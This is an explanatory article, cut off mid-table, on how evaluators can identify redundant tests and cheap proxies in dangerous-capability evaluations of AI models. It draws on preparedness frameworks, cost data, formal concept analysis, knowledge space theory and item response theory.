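# Finding Redundant Tests and Cheap Proxies in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI

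## What dangerous-capability tests are for, and what counts as redundant

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making biological or chemical weapons or attacking computer networks. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. Some tests repeat what others already show, and the most expensive cost thousands of times as much as the cheapest. Evaluators therefore have reason to ask which tests they could drop and when a cheap test could replace an expensive one.

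CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive score alone does not show this. For example, a model's explanation of uranium enrichment is more useful to a state with nuclear facilities than to a novice, who would still lack centrifuges.

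### From test result to decision

Test results matter because developers have set rules that depend on them. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

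OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) records the first use of the upper level. After further evaluations, the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That put the model at Critical for cybersecurity and obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

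### The tests and what they cost

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for judging how people might misuse a model: automated assessments, probing by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who do a task with AI help to people who do it without. Automated assessments range from multiple-choice questions to long tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps.

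Multiple-choice tests are among the cheapest to run, because a program checks the chosen letter against a key and the cost is little more than the price of the model's output. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices, mostly for general benchmarks rather than dangerous-capability tests. It lists a 2022 cost of $85 to $10,926 per commercial model for HELM, a suite of 42 sets of fixed questions and tasks, or roughly $2 to $260 per set.

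Written answers need a grader. The cost of human expert graders is rarely published, and grading with another AI model can cost more than the test itself. PaperBench, a general benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $8,000 in model fees for one agent. Grading the results adds $1,320 with a small model, and would add about $16,600 ($830 per paper) with a stronger one.

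Cybersecurity tests provide cost figures for tasks that agents carry out in software. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models unusually large budgets for hacking exercises. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum below $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to nearly $100. A single run is therefore cheap, and the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats.

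Tests on simulated networks take longer. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete *The Last Ones*, a 32-step attack on an imitation company network, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. A harder network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on it took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. These sums are small compared with the work of building the network, which took AISI five months according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Dropping a finished test therefore saves only the cost of running it, while knowing beforehand that a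 test is not worth building saves more.

Uplift trials need recruits, supervision and, for biology, sometimes a laboratory. One laboratory trial had 153 participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models arrive week by week. Dollar figures for these trials are again scarce, but the speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that thorough and timely capability testing as a whole might cost millions of dollars a year.

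These prices can change with how a test is run. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up.

### Items, tests, batteries and the response matrix

An item is a single question or task. A test is one evaluation with its own score, and it may contain hundreds of items or only one long item, as in a simulated network. A battery is the whole set of tests that evaluators run on a model to judge whether it has dangerous capabilities. The results go into a response matrix, a table with models as rows, items or tests as columns, and pass or fail in each cell.

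Filling in a cell of the matrix requires deciding what counts as a pass. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If one success is enough, both versions pass. If a pass means succeeding more than half the time, only the later version passes, so their rows differ. Any claim that one column repeats another depends on choices like this.

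### Ranking models and detecting a crossed threshold

Evaluators use test batteries to rank models or track progress from one model to the next, and to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold that calls for safeguards. A test can be useless for one purpose and essential for the other. A simulated attack that every existing model fails cannot rank them, but the first success on it may be the event that a threshold rule is meant to detect. An exercise that ranks weak models well may be so much easier than the threshold requires that its results don't affect any decision about safeguards.

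A test's purpose also affects how it should be run. To compare models over time, AISI caps them at 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of short hacking exercises. AISI says this understates what models can do, but without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its measure of progress, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Such a cap is risky when the test is used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, an increase that could put it over a threshold.

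Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model in which the two purposes come apart mathematically. They place all tests on one scale of severity. The evaluator's estimate of how dangerous an AI system is equals the highest severity at which any test detects the capability. This is a lower bound, because tests can miss a capability but, by assumption, never raise a false alarm. A function r(s), the test sensitivity, gives the rate of detection at each severity s. If the threshold is c and the system's true level is some higher value d, then

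P(crossing detected) = 1 − exp(−R), where R is the integral of r(s) from c to d.

R depends only on sensitivity between the threshold and the true level, so tests below the threshold don't increase the chance of detecting a crossing. But they are indispensable for tracking a system that is still below the threshold, because every more severe test fails automatically.

Bova and colleagues worked through hypothetical cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. If tests cover the scale evenly but have a low rate of detection, the probability that evaluators miss the crossing altogether is just under 10%. The probability rises to 40% if testing thins out above level 6, perhaps because money for harder tests has run out. If testing is instead thin below level 6 and dense above it, evaluators again have a good chance of eventually detecting the crossing, provided the dense tests are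 sensitive enough. However, their estimate lags far behind the true level as it rises, so the crossing may surprise them. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and more severe ones.

Under their model's redundancy rule, evaluators can ignore new tests of lower severity once a system has shown danger at some level. The rule depends heavily on the model's single scale, and Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which assessed one language model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, provides some evidence against the scale. In the chemical domain, it found no uplift in scientific accuracy, but help with improving the operational side of existing plans came close to the threshold.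 If technical and operational help can differ like this, a high result for one does not justify skipping the tests of the other.

### Four meanings of redundancy

People who call a test redundant may mean any of four things. The invented response matrix below has an example of each.

| | Web exercise 1 | Web exercise 2 | Reverse-engineering exercise | Simulated network | Short quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
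| Model A | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Model B | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model C | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Model D | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Model E | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |

- Identical results: the two web exercises have the same column, so either could go.
- Results implied by other tests: a model breaks into the network exactly when it passes both web exercise 1 and the reverse-engineering exercise, so an evaluator who knows those two results can fill in the network column without running it.
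- Little statistical information: models that pass the quiz do about as well on the other four tests as models that fail it (2 passes on average against 2.5), so a quiz result barely shifts an estimate of general hacking skill.
- No effect on the decision: if the developer adds safeguards exactly when a model breaks into the network, then web exercise 1 changes nothing once the network result is in, even though it still separates Model C from Model D.

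These meanings lead to different decisions about the quiz. It duplicates no other column, and no combination of passes elsewhere guarantees a pass on it, so a search for identical or implied results would keep it. A statistician who wants one number for hacking skill would drop it. That could be a mistake if the quiz measures a separate skill that matters, because the table would have no other evidence of that skill.

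Redundancy also depends on which other results the evaluator keeps. The network is redundant given the two exercises, and for the safeguards decision the exercises are redundant given the network, but dropping all three leaves nothing to base the decision on. For someone who has to pay for a battery of tests and act on the results, a test is redundant when it adds nothing to a stated decision, for a stated set of models, once the other results are known.

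Whether a test is redundant can depend on the model being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of one biological design test as "necessary but not sufficient" for CB-2, one of the company's capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. If that is right, more expensive tests for CB-2 are redundant for a model that truly fails this one, because the model is below the level. They are still useful for a model that passes, since it may or may not have reached the level.

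Under all four meanings, a test is redundant only relative to a set of models. If a sixth model passed web exercise 1 and the reverse-engineering exercise but failed web exercise 2 and the network, the first two redundancies in the table would no longer hold. Such a model is easy to imagine, because short exercises test skills in isolation, as AISI points out, whereas a network attack requires chaining dozens of steps.

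Zero Energy is a real example of a test whose usefulness depends on which models are compared. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An evaluator with results for only GPT-5.6 Sol and weaker models would presumably have seen nothing but failures, which are no use for ranking. Adding the two Astra models makes the test useful, because it separates them from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the evaluator compares only the Astra models, the test is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to tell them apart. Engadget notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, so even the people who build a test can misjudge how long it will stay informative.

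### Two uses of the word "proxy"

Every safe test is a proxy for a real harm, because evaluators can't carry out something like a biological attack to find out whether a model would help with it. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they instead measure intermediate things, such as whether the model gives accurate information or shortens the time needed for planning.

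*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "proxy" this way in describing how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, first lists strategies for causing the harm. It then designs "proxy tasks" such that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out the strategies. Finally, the developer shows that the model fails the tasks even after extra training on them. The argument fails if the red team has overlooked a strategy, or if the extra training has not brought out what the model can do.

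A cheap test can also serve as a proxy for a costly one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes this for uplift trials. Researchers would use past trials on older models to fit a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. For a minor new version, they would run only the benchmarks, and reserve human trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift exceeds a preset limit. The human trial is the target test, the one whose result evaluators would like to know without running it, and the benchmark is the cheap proxy.

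The two links can fail separately. Short hacking exercises might perfectly predict which models break into an undefended simulated network, while success on that network is a poor guide to attacks on a company with active defenders. Evaluators cannot stage the harm to check whether the target test predicts it. They can check whether the proxy predicts the target test by running both on the same models, although a close match on past models does not by itself justify replacing the target test with the proxy.

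## Redundancy as logical implication: formal concept analysis

An evaluator can see at a glance when one column in a table of five tests repeats another or follows from two others, but with thirty tests, they need a systematic method such as formal concept analysis. This method takes a table of yes-or-no entries and finds every rule of the form "whatever has these properties also has that one". Wille wrote the founding paper, *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (1982, reprinted 2009), to make lattice theory, a branch of algebra about ordered structures, concrete enough for people outside the field to use.

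Computer scientists have since applied the method to security data. In *Formal concept analysis and attribute dependencies of NIST data leakage case*, Antoni, Sokol and colleagues (2025) used it to analyse 10,306 event-log entries from a simulated data theft. One literature search found no published use of the method on a battery of dangerous-capability tests, though one may exist, so the example here uses an invented battery.

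### An invented battery

The battery has six tests:

- A: biology multiple choice
- B: protocol troubleshooting, in which the model finds the fault in a laboratory procedure
- C: short hacking exercises
- D: a long simulated network attack
- E: biology design by a software agent
- F: a second biology multiple-choice set

Eight invented models have taken all six. A dash means a fail.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
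|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Model 2 | pass | – | – | – | – | pass |
| Model 3 | – | – | pass | – | – | – |
| Model 4 | pass | – | pass | – | – | pass |
| Model 5 | pass | pass | – | – | – | pass |
| Model 6 | pass | pass | pass | – | pass | pass |
| Model 7 | pass | – | pass | pass | – | pass |
| Model 8 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

In formal concept analysis, a response matrix like this one is a formal context, with the models as its objects and the tests as its attributes. The extent of a test is the set of models that pass it, so the extent of B is {5, 6, 8}. The extent of several tests is the set of models that pass all of them. The intent of a group of models is the set of tests that every model in the group passes.

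The closure of a set of tests contains every test passed by all the models that pass the whole set. For example, only models 6 and 8 pass both B and C, and the tests they both pass are A, B, C, E and F. The closure of {B, C} is therefore {A, B, C, E, F}, which means that any model in this table that passes B and C also passes A, E and F. A set is closed if it equals its closure.

### Duplicate and reducible tests

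F has the same extent as A, so it duplicates A and the evaluator can drop either one. Suppose F goes.

A formal concept is a pair made of a set of models and a set of tests, such that these models are exactly the ones that pass all these tests, and these tests are exactly the ones that all these models pass. Five tests could produce up to 32 concepts. Without F, the invented table has 8:

| Tests passed by all (intent) | Models (extent) | Concepts directly below |
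|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 8 | A; C |
| A | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | AB; AC |
| C | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | AC |
| AC | 4, 6, 7, 8 | ABCE; ACD |
| AB | 5, 6, 8 | ABCE |
| ABCE | 6, 8 | ABCDE |
| ACD | 7, 8 | ABCDE |
| ABCDE | 8 | none |

The concepts form the concept lattice when ordered by their extents, with the largest at the top. Each step down the lattice requires more passes and leaves fewer models. The lattice has two branches below AC because model 6 also passes biology design and model 7 also passes the network attack, but neither passes both. The models therefore can't all be ranked on a single scale of ability.

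A test is reducible if the models that pass it are exactly those that pass all of some set of other, more widely passed tests. To check E, the evaluator takes the extents of B and C and keeps what they share:

{5, 6, 8} ∩ {3, 4, 6, 7, 8} = {6, 8}

That is the extent of E, so someone who knows a model's results on B and C can fill in its result on E, and deleting E's column leaves the shape of the lattice unchanged. D does not reduce in this way, because the only more widely passed tests whose extents contain D's extent, {7, 8}, are A and C, and four models pass both. Removing E and F leaves A, B, C and D.

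This calculation doesn't account for the cost of the tests or the decision they inform. It removed a cheap quiz and an agent exercise but kept the network attack, which might well be the most expensive of the six tests. If the decision about safeguards depends on biology design, dropping E means basing that decision on a pattern in eight models.

### Implications and the canonical basis

An implication is a rule, true of every model in the table, that passing certain tests goes with passing another. "B → A" means that every model that passes B also passes A. A rule X → Y holds when the extent of X lies inside the extent of Y. (A test that no model has passed implies every other test, because no model can break the rule.)

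Even a small table has a great many valid implications, most of them trivial or derivable from others. Guigues and Duquenne (1986), in *Familles minimales d'implications informatives résultant d'un tableau de données binaires*, gave the standard way of condensing them. Their canonical basis, also called the stem base, is a smallest possible set of implications from which all the others follow. For the invented table without F it has four members:

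- B → A
- D → A and C
- E → A, B and C
- A, B and C → E

Other rules follow by chaining. A model that passes B and C also passes A, by the rule B → A, and therefore passes E, by the last rule. B and C would be enough as the premise of that last rule, but every premise in the canonical basis must be a pseudo-intent. A pseudo-intent is a set of tests that is not closed but contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-intent inside it. {B, C} is not a pseudo-intent because it contains B without A, so the last rule uses {A, B, C}.

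A model whose passes were exactly {A, B, C} would break the rule about E and leave the other three intact. This is useful in practice because every premise in a canonical basis likewise describes a single model that would refute only that premise's rule. Rudolph (2007) made the related observation that a pseudo-intent can be added to the closed sets without forcing any further additions.

*Two Basic Algorithms in Concept Analysis* (Ganter, 1984) introduced the algorithm for finding closed sets and a minimal family of implications. In the worst case, the number of concepts doubles with each extra test, so 20 tests could produce about a million, which a computer can still list. Real tables usually have far fewer. The event logs that Antoni and colleagues studied had 11 yes-or-no properties, which allow 2,048 combinations, but produced only 26 concepts.

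An implication shows which passes go together but not why. E → B is plausible, since an agent that designs something biological probably needs to notice faults in a procedure. But breaking into a network requires no knowledge of biology, so D → A probably holds because a model good enough for the network attack is also good at quizzes. A model trained on security work alone could pass D and fail A.

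### A ninth model

Suppose a ninth model passes only A, B, C and F. Models 6, 8 and 9 now pass both B and C, but still only 6 and 8 pass E. E is no longer reducible, and an evaluator who had dropped it would have credited model 9 with a design ability it lacks.

The lattice gains one concept, for the set {A, B, C}. The canonical basis (again without F) still has four rules, but the last becomes "A, B, C and D → E". This weaker rule holds in the table because only model 8 passes all four tests in the premise.

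### How much a rule without exceptions proves

The trouble was visible beforehand. Before model 9, the rule that B and C imply E had the support of two models. If the rule fails for a proportion p of all models that pass its premise, the chance that n independent models show no exception is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

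For n = 2, the bound is 78%. Two models without an exception are thus compatible with a rule that is wrong for three models out of four. The other rules in the original table do little better:

| Rule | Models that pass the premise | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A → F | 6 | 39% |
| F → A | 6 | 39% |
| B → A | 3 | 63% |
| D → A and C | 2 | 78% |
| E → A, B and C | 2 | 78% |
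| B and C → E | 2 | 78% |

An evaluator would need 59 independent models, with no exceptions among them, to bring the bound under 5%. Costly tests are the least likely to have results for that many models.

Models are also not independent, because developers release several sizes and versions of a model and other companies build on published ones. If 60 models came from 12 families of five, and the models in each family always passed or failed together, the evaluator would have only 12 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 22%.

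The search for rules also introduces bias. The bound is correct for a rule chosen before anyone looks at the results, but formal concept analysis searches all possible rules and keeps those without exceptions. A battery of 20 tests allows 3,420 rules with two tests in the premise and one in the conclusion. If the results were coin tosses, a quarter of the rules with two supporting models would hold by chance. Evaluators can guard against this by finding rules on some models and checking them on others, though this leaves even fewer models for each step.

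The formula also assumes that future models are drawn from the same population as past ones. New models tend to be stronger and trained differently, so a failure rate estimated from old models may be too low for them.

### Errors in the results

So far, we have assumed that each cell is correct. In practice, a model that can do a task sometimes fails it because a tool crashes or an attempt goes badly, and a weak model sometimes passes by luck.

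A single error can change the analysis a lot. If someone mistakenly records that model 8 failed F, then F no longer duplicates A, and the number of concepts in the six-test table rises from 8 to 14. If each of the 48 cells has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong is 91%.

Testing more models makes a false exception to a true rule more likely. Suppose that a rule is true and that 20 models pass its premise. Each should also pass the conclusion, but has a 5% chance of a wrong result there. The probability of at least one false exception is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With the 59 models needed to bring the upper bound under 5%, it is 95%. A table large enough to establish a strict implication will therefore probably contain an error that appears to refute it.

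Rerunning the test is the most direct remedy when only a few cells are in doubt. If errors are independent, a model that can pass E would fail it three times in a row about once in 8,000 cases. Rerunning won't correct an error with a lasting cause, such as a model refusing biology tasks every time.

### Rules that allow exceptions

Evaluators can also use *partial* implications, which hold for most of the objects in a table. The theory has included these since at least 1991, when *Implications partielles dans un contexte* appeared. A rule's support is the number of models that pass all the tests in both its premise and its conclusion. Its confidence, which Antoni and colleagues define for their event logs, is the support divided by the number of models that pass all the tests in the premise. An exact implication has 100% confidence. With the ninth model included, the rule that B and C imply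 E has a support of 2 and a confidence of 67%.

The evaluator has to decide how many exceptions to tolerate. With 20 models and 5% errors, accepting up to three exceptions would keep a true rule 98% of the time. But about 41% of the time, it would also keep a rule that fails for one model in five. No threshold removes this trade-off. Testing more models would ease it, as would running more attempts per model, which lowers the error rate.

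A rule with high confidence can also be uninformative, so its confidence should be compared with the pass rate of its conclusion. In the nine-model table, 83% of the models that pass C also pass A, but 78% of all the models pass A, so knowing that a model passes C adds almost no information about whether it passes A. The rule that B and C imply E has a lower confidence, 67%, but is more informative because only 22% of all the models pass E.

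Partial rules also cannot be chained safely, and the canonical basis depends on chaining. Suppose that 9 of the 10 models that pass X also pass Y, and that 90 of the 100 models that pass Y also pass Z. Both rules have 90% confidence. Yet it's possible that no model passes both X and Z, because the 9 models that pass X and Y may all be among the 10 that pass Y but fail Z, and the tenth model that passes X may fail Z too. Evaluators therefore have to check each partial rule against the table.

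Another approach is to change the table so that fewer pairs of objects are incomparable, meaning that neither object has all the attributes of the other. Models 6 and 7 are such a pair. The algorithm in *Simplifying contextual structures* (Düntsch and Gediga, 2015) flips one cell at a time, choosing the flip that removes the most incomparable pairs, until it reaches a set target or no flip helps. On a table of 17 bacteria and 16 characteristics, it reduced the share of incomparable pairs from 81% to about 35% by changing 19 of the 272 cells.

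This is risky for dangerous-capability tests. The algorithm flips cells because they don't fit the pattern, with no evidence that they are wrong, so it could erase a model's first success on a hard test. Using the flips as a list of results to rerun would be safer.

### Knowledge space theory

Mathematical psychologists had the same difficulties with school tests, and their theory allows for errors. Knowledge space theory began with a 1985 paper by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) describes a student by a knowledge state instead of a score. A knowledge state is the exact set of problem types that the student has mastered. Only some sets are possible states, because some problem types depend on others. One selection of 37 algebra problem types has 4,615 states, out of about 137 billion conceivable sets.

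A knowledge space is closed under union, meaning that combining any two states gives another state. Concept lattices are closed under intersection. Düntsch and Gediga explain that the two structures are related through the complement of the table, in which passes and fails are swapped.

The difference matters for E. In the original eight-model table, leaving F aside, model 5 has the state {A, B} and model 3 has the state {C}. Closure under union requires that {A, B, C} also be a possible state, and the ninth model turned out to have it. If B and C can each occur without E, a knowledge space never allows the rule that B and C together imply E. Closure under union is therefore the more cautious assumption for someone deciding whether to drop a costly test. However, its justification comes from teaching, where a student who knows more should not find it harder to learn the next thing, and nobody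 has shown that training a model works the same way.

Knowledge spaces also capture rules that ordinary implications miss. Suppose an attacker can enter a network either through a flaw in its web software or with a stolen password, and a separate exercise tests each skill. A model needs only one of the skills to get in, so passing the network test does not imply passing any particular exercise. But a model that fails both exercises also fails the network test. Doignon and Falmagne build knowledge spaces from rules of this kind. Teachers judge the simple rules. For pairs of problem types, a computer estimates from past assessments how often students who failed both also failed a third, and it accepts the rule if the proportion exceeds a threshold.

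### Careless errors and lucky guesses

The theory keeps a learner's true state apart from the results. Each problem type q has a careless-error rate β, the chance of failing q despite having mastered it, and a lucky-guess rate η, the chance of passing q without having mastered it. Hence

P(pass q) = 1 − β if q is in the learner's state, and η if it is not.

If errors on different tests are independent, multiplying these chances gives the probability of a whole row of results given each possible state. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each state given the row.

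The ninth model, for example, passed A, B and C out of tests A to E. Suppose that β and η are 5% for every test. The result might be accurate, or the model might be able to do E but have slipped, or it might have been lucky on B or C. If the eight original states and {A, B, C} were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the result is accurate is 86%. If the evaluator had given {A, B, C} a prior probability of only 1%, because no earlier model had shown it, that probability drops to 32%. Evaluators still have to judge what is plausible, and the calculation requires them to express that judgement as a number.

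Doignon and Falmagne warn that lucky guesses can make an assessment practically useless, and they advise against multiple-choice questions for this reason. Guessing is less of a problem for tests like A and F. It gives a one-in-four chance of getting a single four-option question right, but almost no chance of reaching a high pass mark over a hundred such questions.

Falmagne and his students turned the theory into a commercial teaching system, ALEKS. It picks the question for which the student's chance of answering correctly is closest to 50%, updates the probabilities of the states, and repeats this 25 to 35 times. If all eight rows of the invented table were equally likely and there were no errors, the same rule could identify a model's row after two to four tests instead of six. But the rule ignores cost, so it would treat the network attack like any other test.

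ALEKS has tested at scale whether students' answers to some questions predict their answers to others. The system asks each student one extra question and leaves the answer out of the assessment. Over 125,786 assessments, the correlation between the predicted and actual results on this question was 0.58, or 0.67 after a correction for careless errors. The predictions are useful but fall far short of implications that always hold, and they took more data than evaluators of AI models are likely to have.

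### Do language models respect prerequisites?

The theory can be applied to AI models by treating each model as a student. *Hierarchy Representation of Data in Machine Learnings* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this with made-up results for 12 models on 10 tasks. It allows exceptions in an unusual way, by considering only the models that pass exactly one of two tasks. Task q requires task p if the share of these models that pass q is within a set tolerance, such as 5%.

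Han and colleagues prove that tolerant rules of this type can be chained, unlike rules based on confidence. But the definition leaves out models that pass both tasks. Suppose 95 models pass only p, 5 pass only q, and none passes both. These results meet the tolerance, even though no model that passes q also passes p. Meeting the tolerance shows only that p is easier than q, which is not enough to call either task redundant.

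*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, September 2026) compared eight language models with 18,066 students on 4,118 mathematics questions. It did not test dangerous capabilities. It used a list of 480 concepts from New York State's school standards, which also record which concepts depend on which. GPT-4.1 mini assigned concepts to each question. One question counts as a prerequisite of another if each of its concepts is either the same as, or a prerequisite of, a concept in the other question. Questions had 16.4 prerequisites on average.

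For each question a learner answered correctly, Cui and colleagues calculated the share of its prerequisites that the learner also answered correctly. The table gives their results for the students and five of the models.

| | All questions answered correctly | Prerequisites of correct answers also correct | Correct answers with every prerequisite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |
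| Qwen3 80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 29.9% | 8.2% |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the best model scores well below the students. Occasional careless errors lower this measure sharply. A learner who had mastered everything but made careless errors 5% of the time would get all 16 prerequisites of a question right in only 44% of cases.

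Comparing the first two columns is more informative, for the same reason that confidence needs a comparison with the pass rate. Students got 79.6% of all questions right, but 93.6% of the prerequisites of questions they had answered correctly, a difference of 14 points. For Qwen3 80B the difference is 1.4 points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it is 0.9. So a correct answer from one of these models was almost no evidence that it could also do the prerequisites. (The baseline is rough, since prerequisites may be easier or harder than the average question.)

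Mistakes in assigning concepts to questions might have blurred the order. A manual check of 400 questions found that GPT-4.1 mini had labelled 79.3% of them correctly. The gap between students and models hardly changed when only the correctly labelled questions were counted. On those questions, students had every prerequisite right for 81.6% of their correct answers, compared with 55.7% for the best model.

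In a second experiment, the researchers showed models three worked examples before each question. If models relied on prerequisites as students are supposed to, examples of prerequisite skills should have helped most. Those examples changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by −0.56, +0.70 and +0.50 percentage points, and randomly chosen examples often worked just as well. Examples that covered the same skill as the question, or had similar wording, helped more.

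The most relevant result for redundancy between tests is a measure of overlap. If all models acquired abilities in the same order, a stronger model could do everything a weaker one can. Cui and colleagues measured how far this holds on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete inclusion. Groups of weak, middling and strong students scored close to 1. Open models overlapped fairly strongly with each other, which Cui and colleagues attribute to shared training data. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.38.

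The comparison favors the students. A question counted as known to a group if more than half of the group's answers to it were correct, which averages out individual mistakes, while each model was scored only on its own answers. The low score for the two commercial models is still a reason for caution about applying one model's results to another. It implies that GPT-4.1 mini, the slightly more accurate of the two, missed about 9% of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right.

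The study covers one subject, and its models were not the strongest available in September 2026. It gives evaluators a reason not to apply an order of difficulty from human training to AI models, for instance by assuming that a model able to design an experiment can also troubleshoot one. They would have to establish such a rule from AI models' results, and related models with shared training data would provide less evidence than the same number of independent models.

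## Redundancy as low information: item response theory and factor analysis

Formal concept analysis treats every pass and fail as correct, so one wrong result can overturn a rule. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, treats each result as partly due to chance. It assumes that each AI model has an unobserved level of ability, and that a higher level makes a pass more likely. An item is redundant if its result would barely reduce the uncertainty about a model's ability.

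### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

- θ (theta) is the model's latent ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model passes it half the time.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

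One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e^a, which is 2.7 for an item with a = 1 and 7.4 for an item with a = 2.

Analysts estimate all these quantities together by finding the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so they usually set the average ability in the calibration set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A model with θ = 2 is then two standard deviations above the average. Recalibrating on stronger models would give the same model a lower θ. An evaluator who wants a lasting threshold should therefore define it by performance on a task, for instance as the ability at which a model breaks into a certain simulated network half the time.

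Ability also differs from the percentage of items passed. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, notes that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Suppose a test has two items with b = 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 1. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, a model that passes only the a = 2 item gets an estimate of 0.22, and a model that passes only the a = 1 item gets −0.22.

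### Versions with one, three and four parameters

The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter version adds a floor c, the chance that a model with almost no ability passes, which is about 25% for a four-option question. The four-parameter version also adds a ceiling d, the chance that a model with unlimited ability passes:

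P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The floor and the shortfall 1 − d correspond to the lucky-guess and careless-error rates in knowledge space theory. In these versions, b is the ability at which the chance of passing is halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

The best-fitting version depends on the data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared all four versions on benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness and chose the two-parameter version. The one-parameter version scored best on seven of the eight benchmarks under one criterion that penalises extra parameters, but it assumes that all items in a benchmark have the same discrimination, and the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the fit improved with each added parameter, up to three,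 on most parts of two multilingual benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge.

### How much an item adds

Let x be 1 if a model passes an item and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood, which measures how well an ability θ accounts for that result, is

ℓ(θ) = x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P).

In the two-parameter model, P rises with θ at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope of ℓ simplifies to a(x − P). This slope is positive after a pass and negative after a fail, and it averages zero at the true ability. Since x has variance P(1 − P), the variance of the slope is

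I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

This is the item information. It is small when P is near 0 or 1, because the result is then almost certain in advance. It peaks at a²/4 when θ = b. A floor lowers it. For an item with a = 2, a 25% chance of guessing correctly cuts the information at θ = b from 1.0 to 0.6.

If the results are independent once ability is fixed, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is approximately

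SE(θ) = 1/√(sum of the items' information).

The table compares a sharp item of average difficulty with a less sharp but harder one.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
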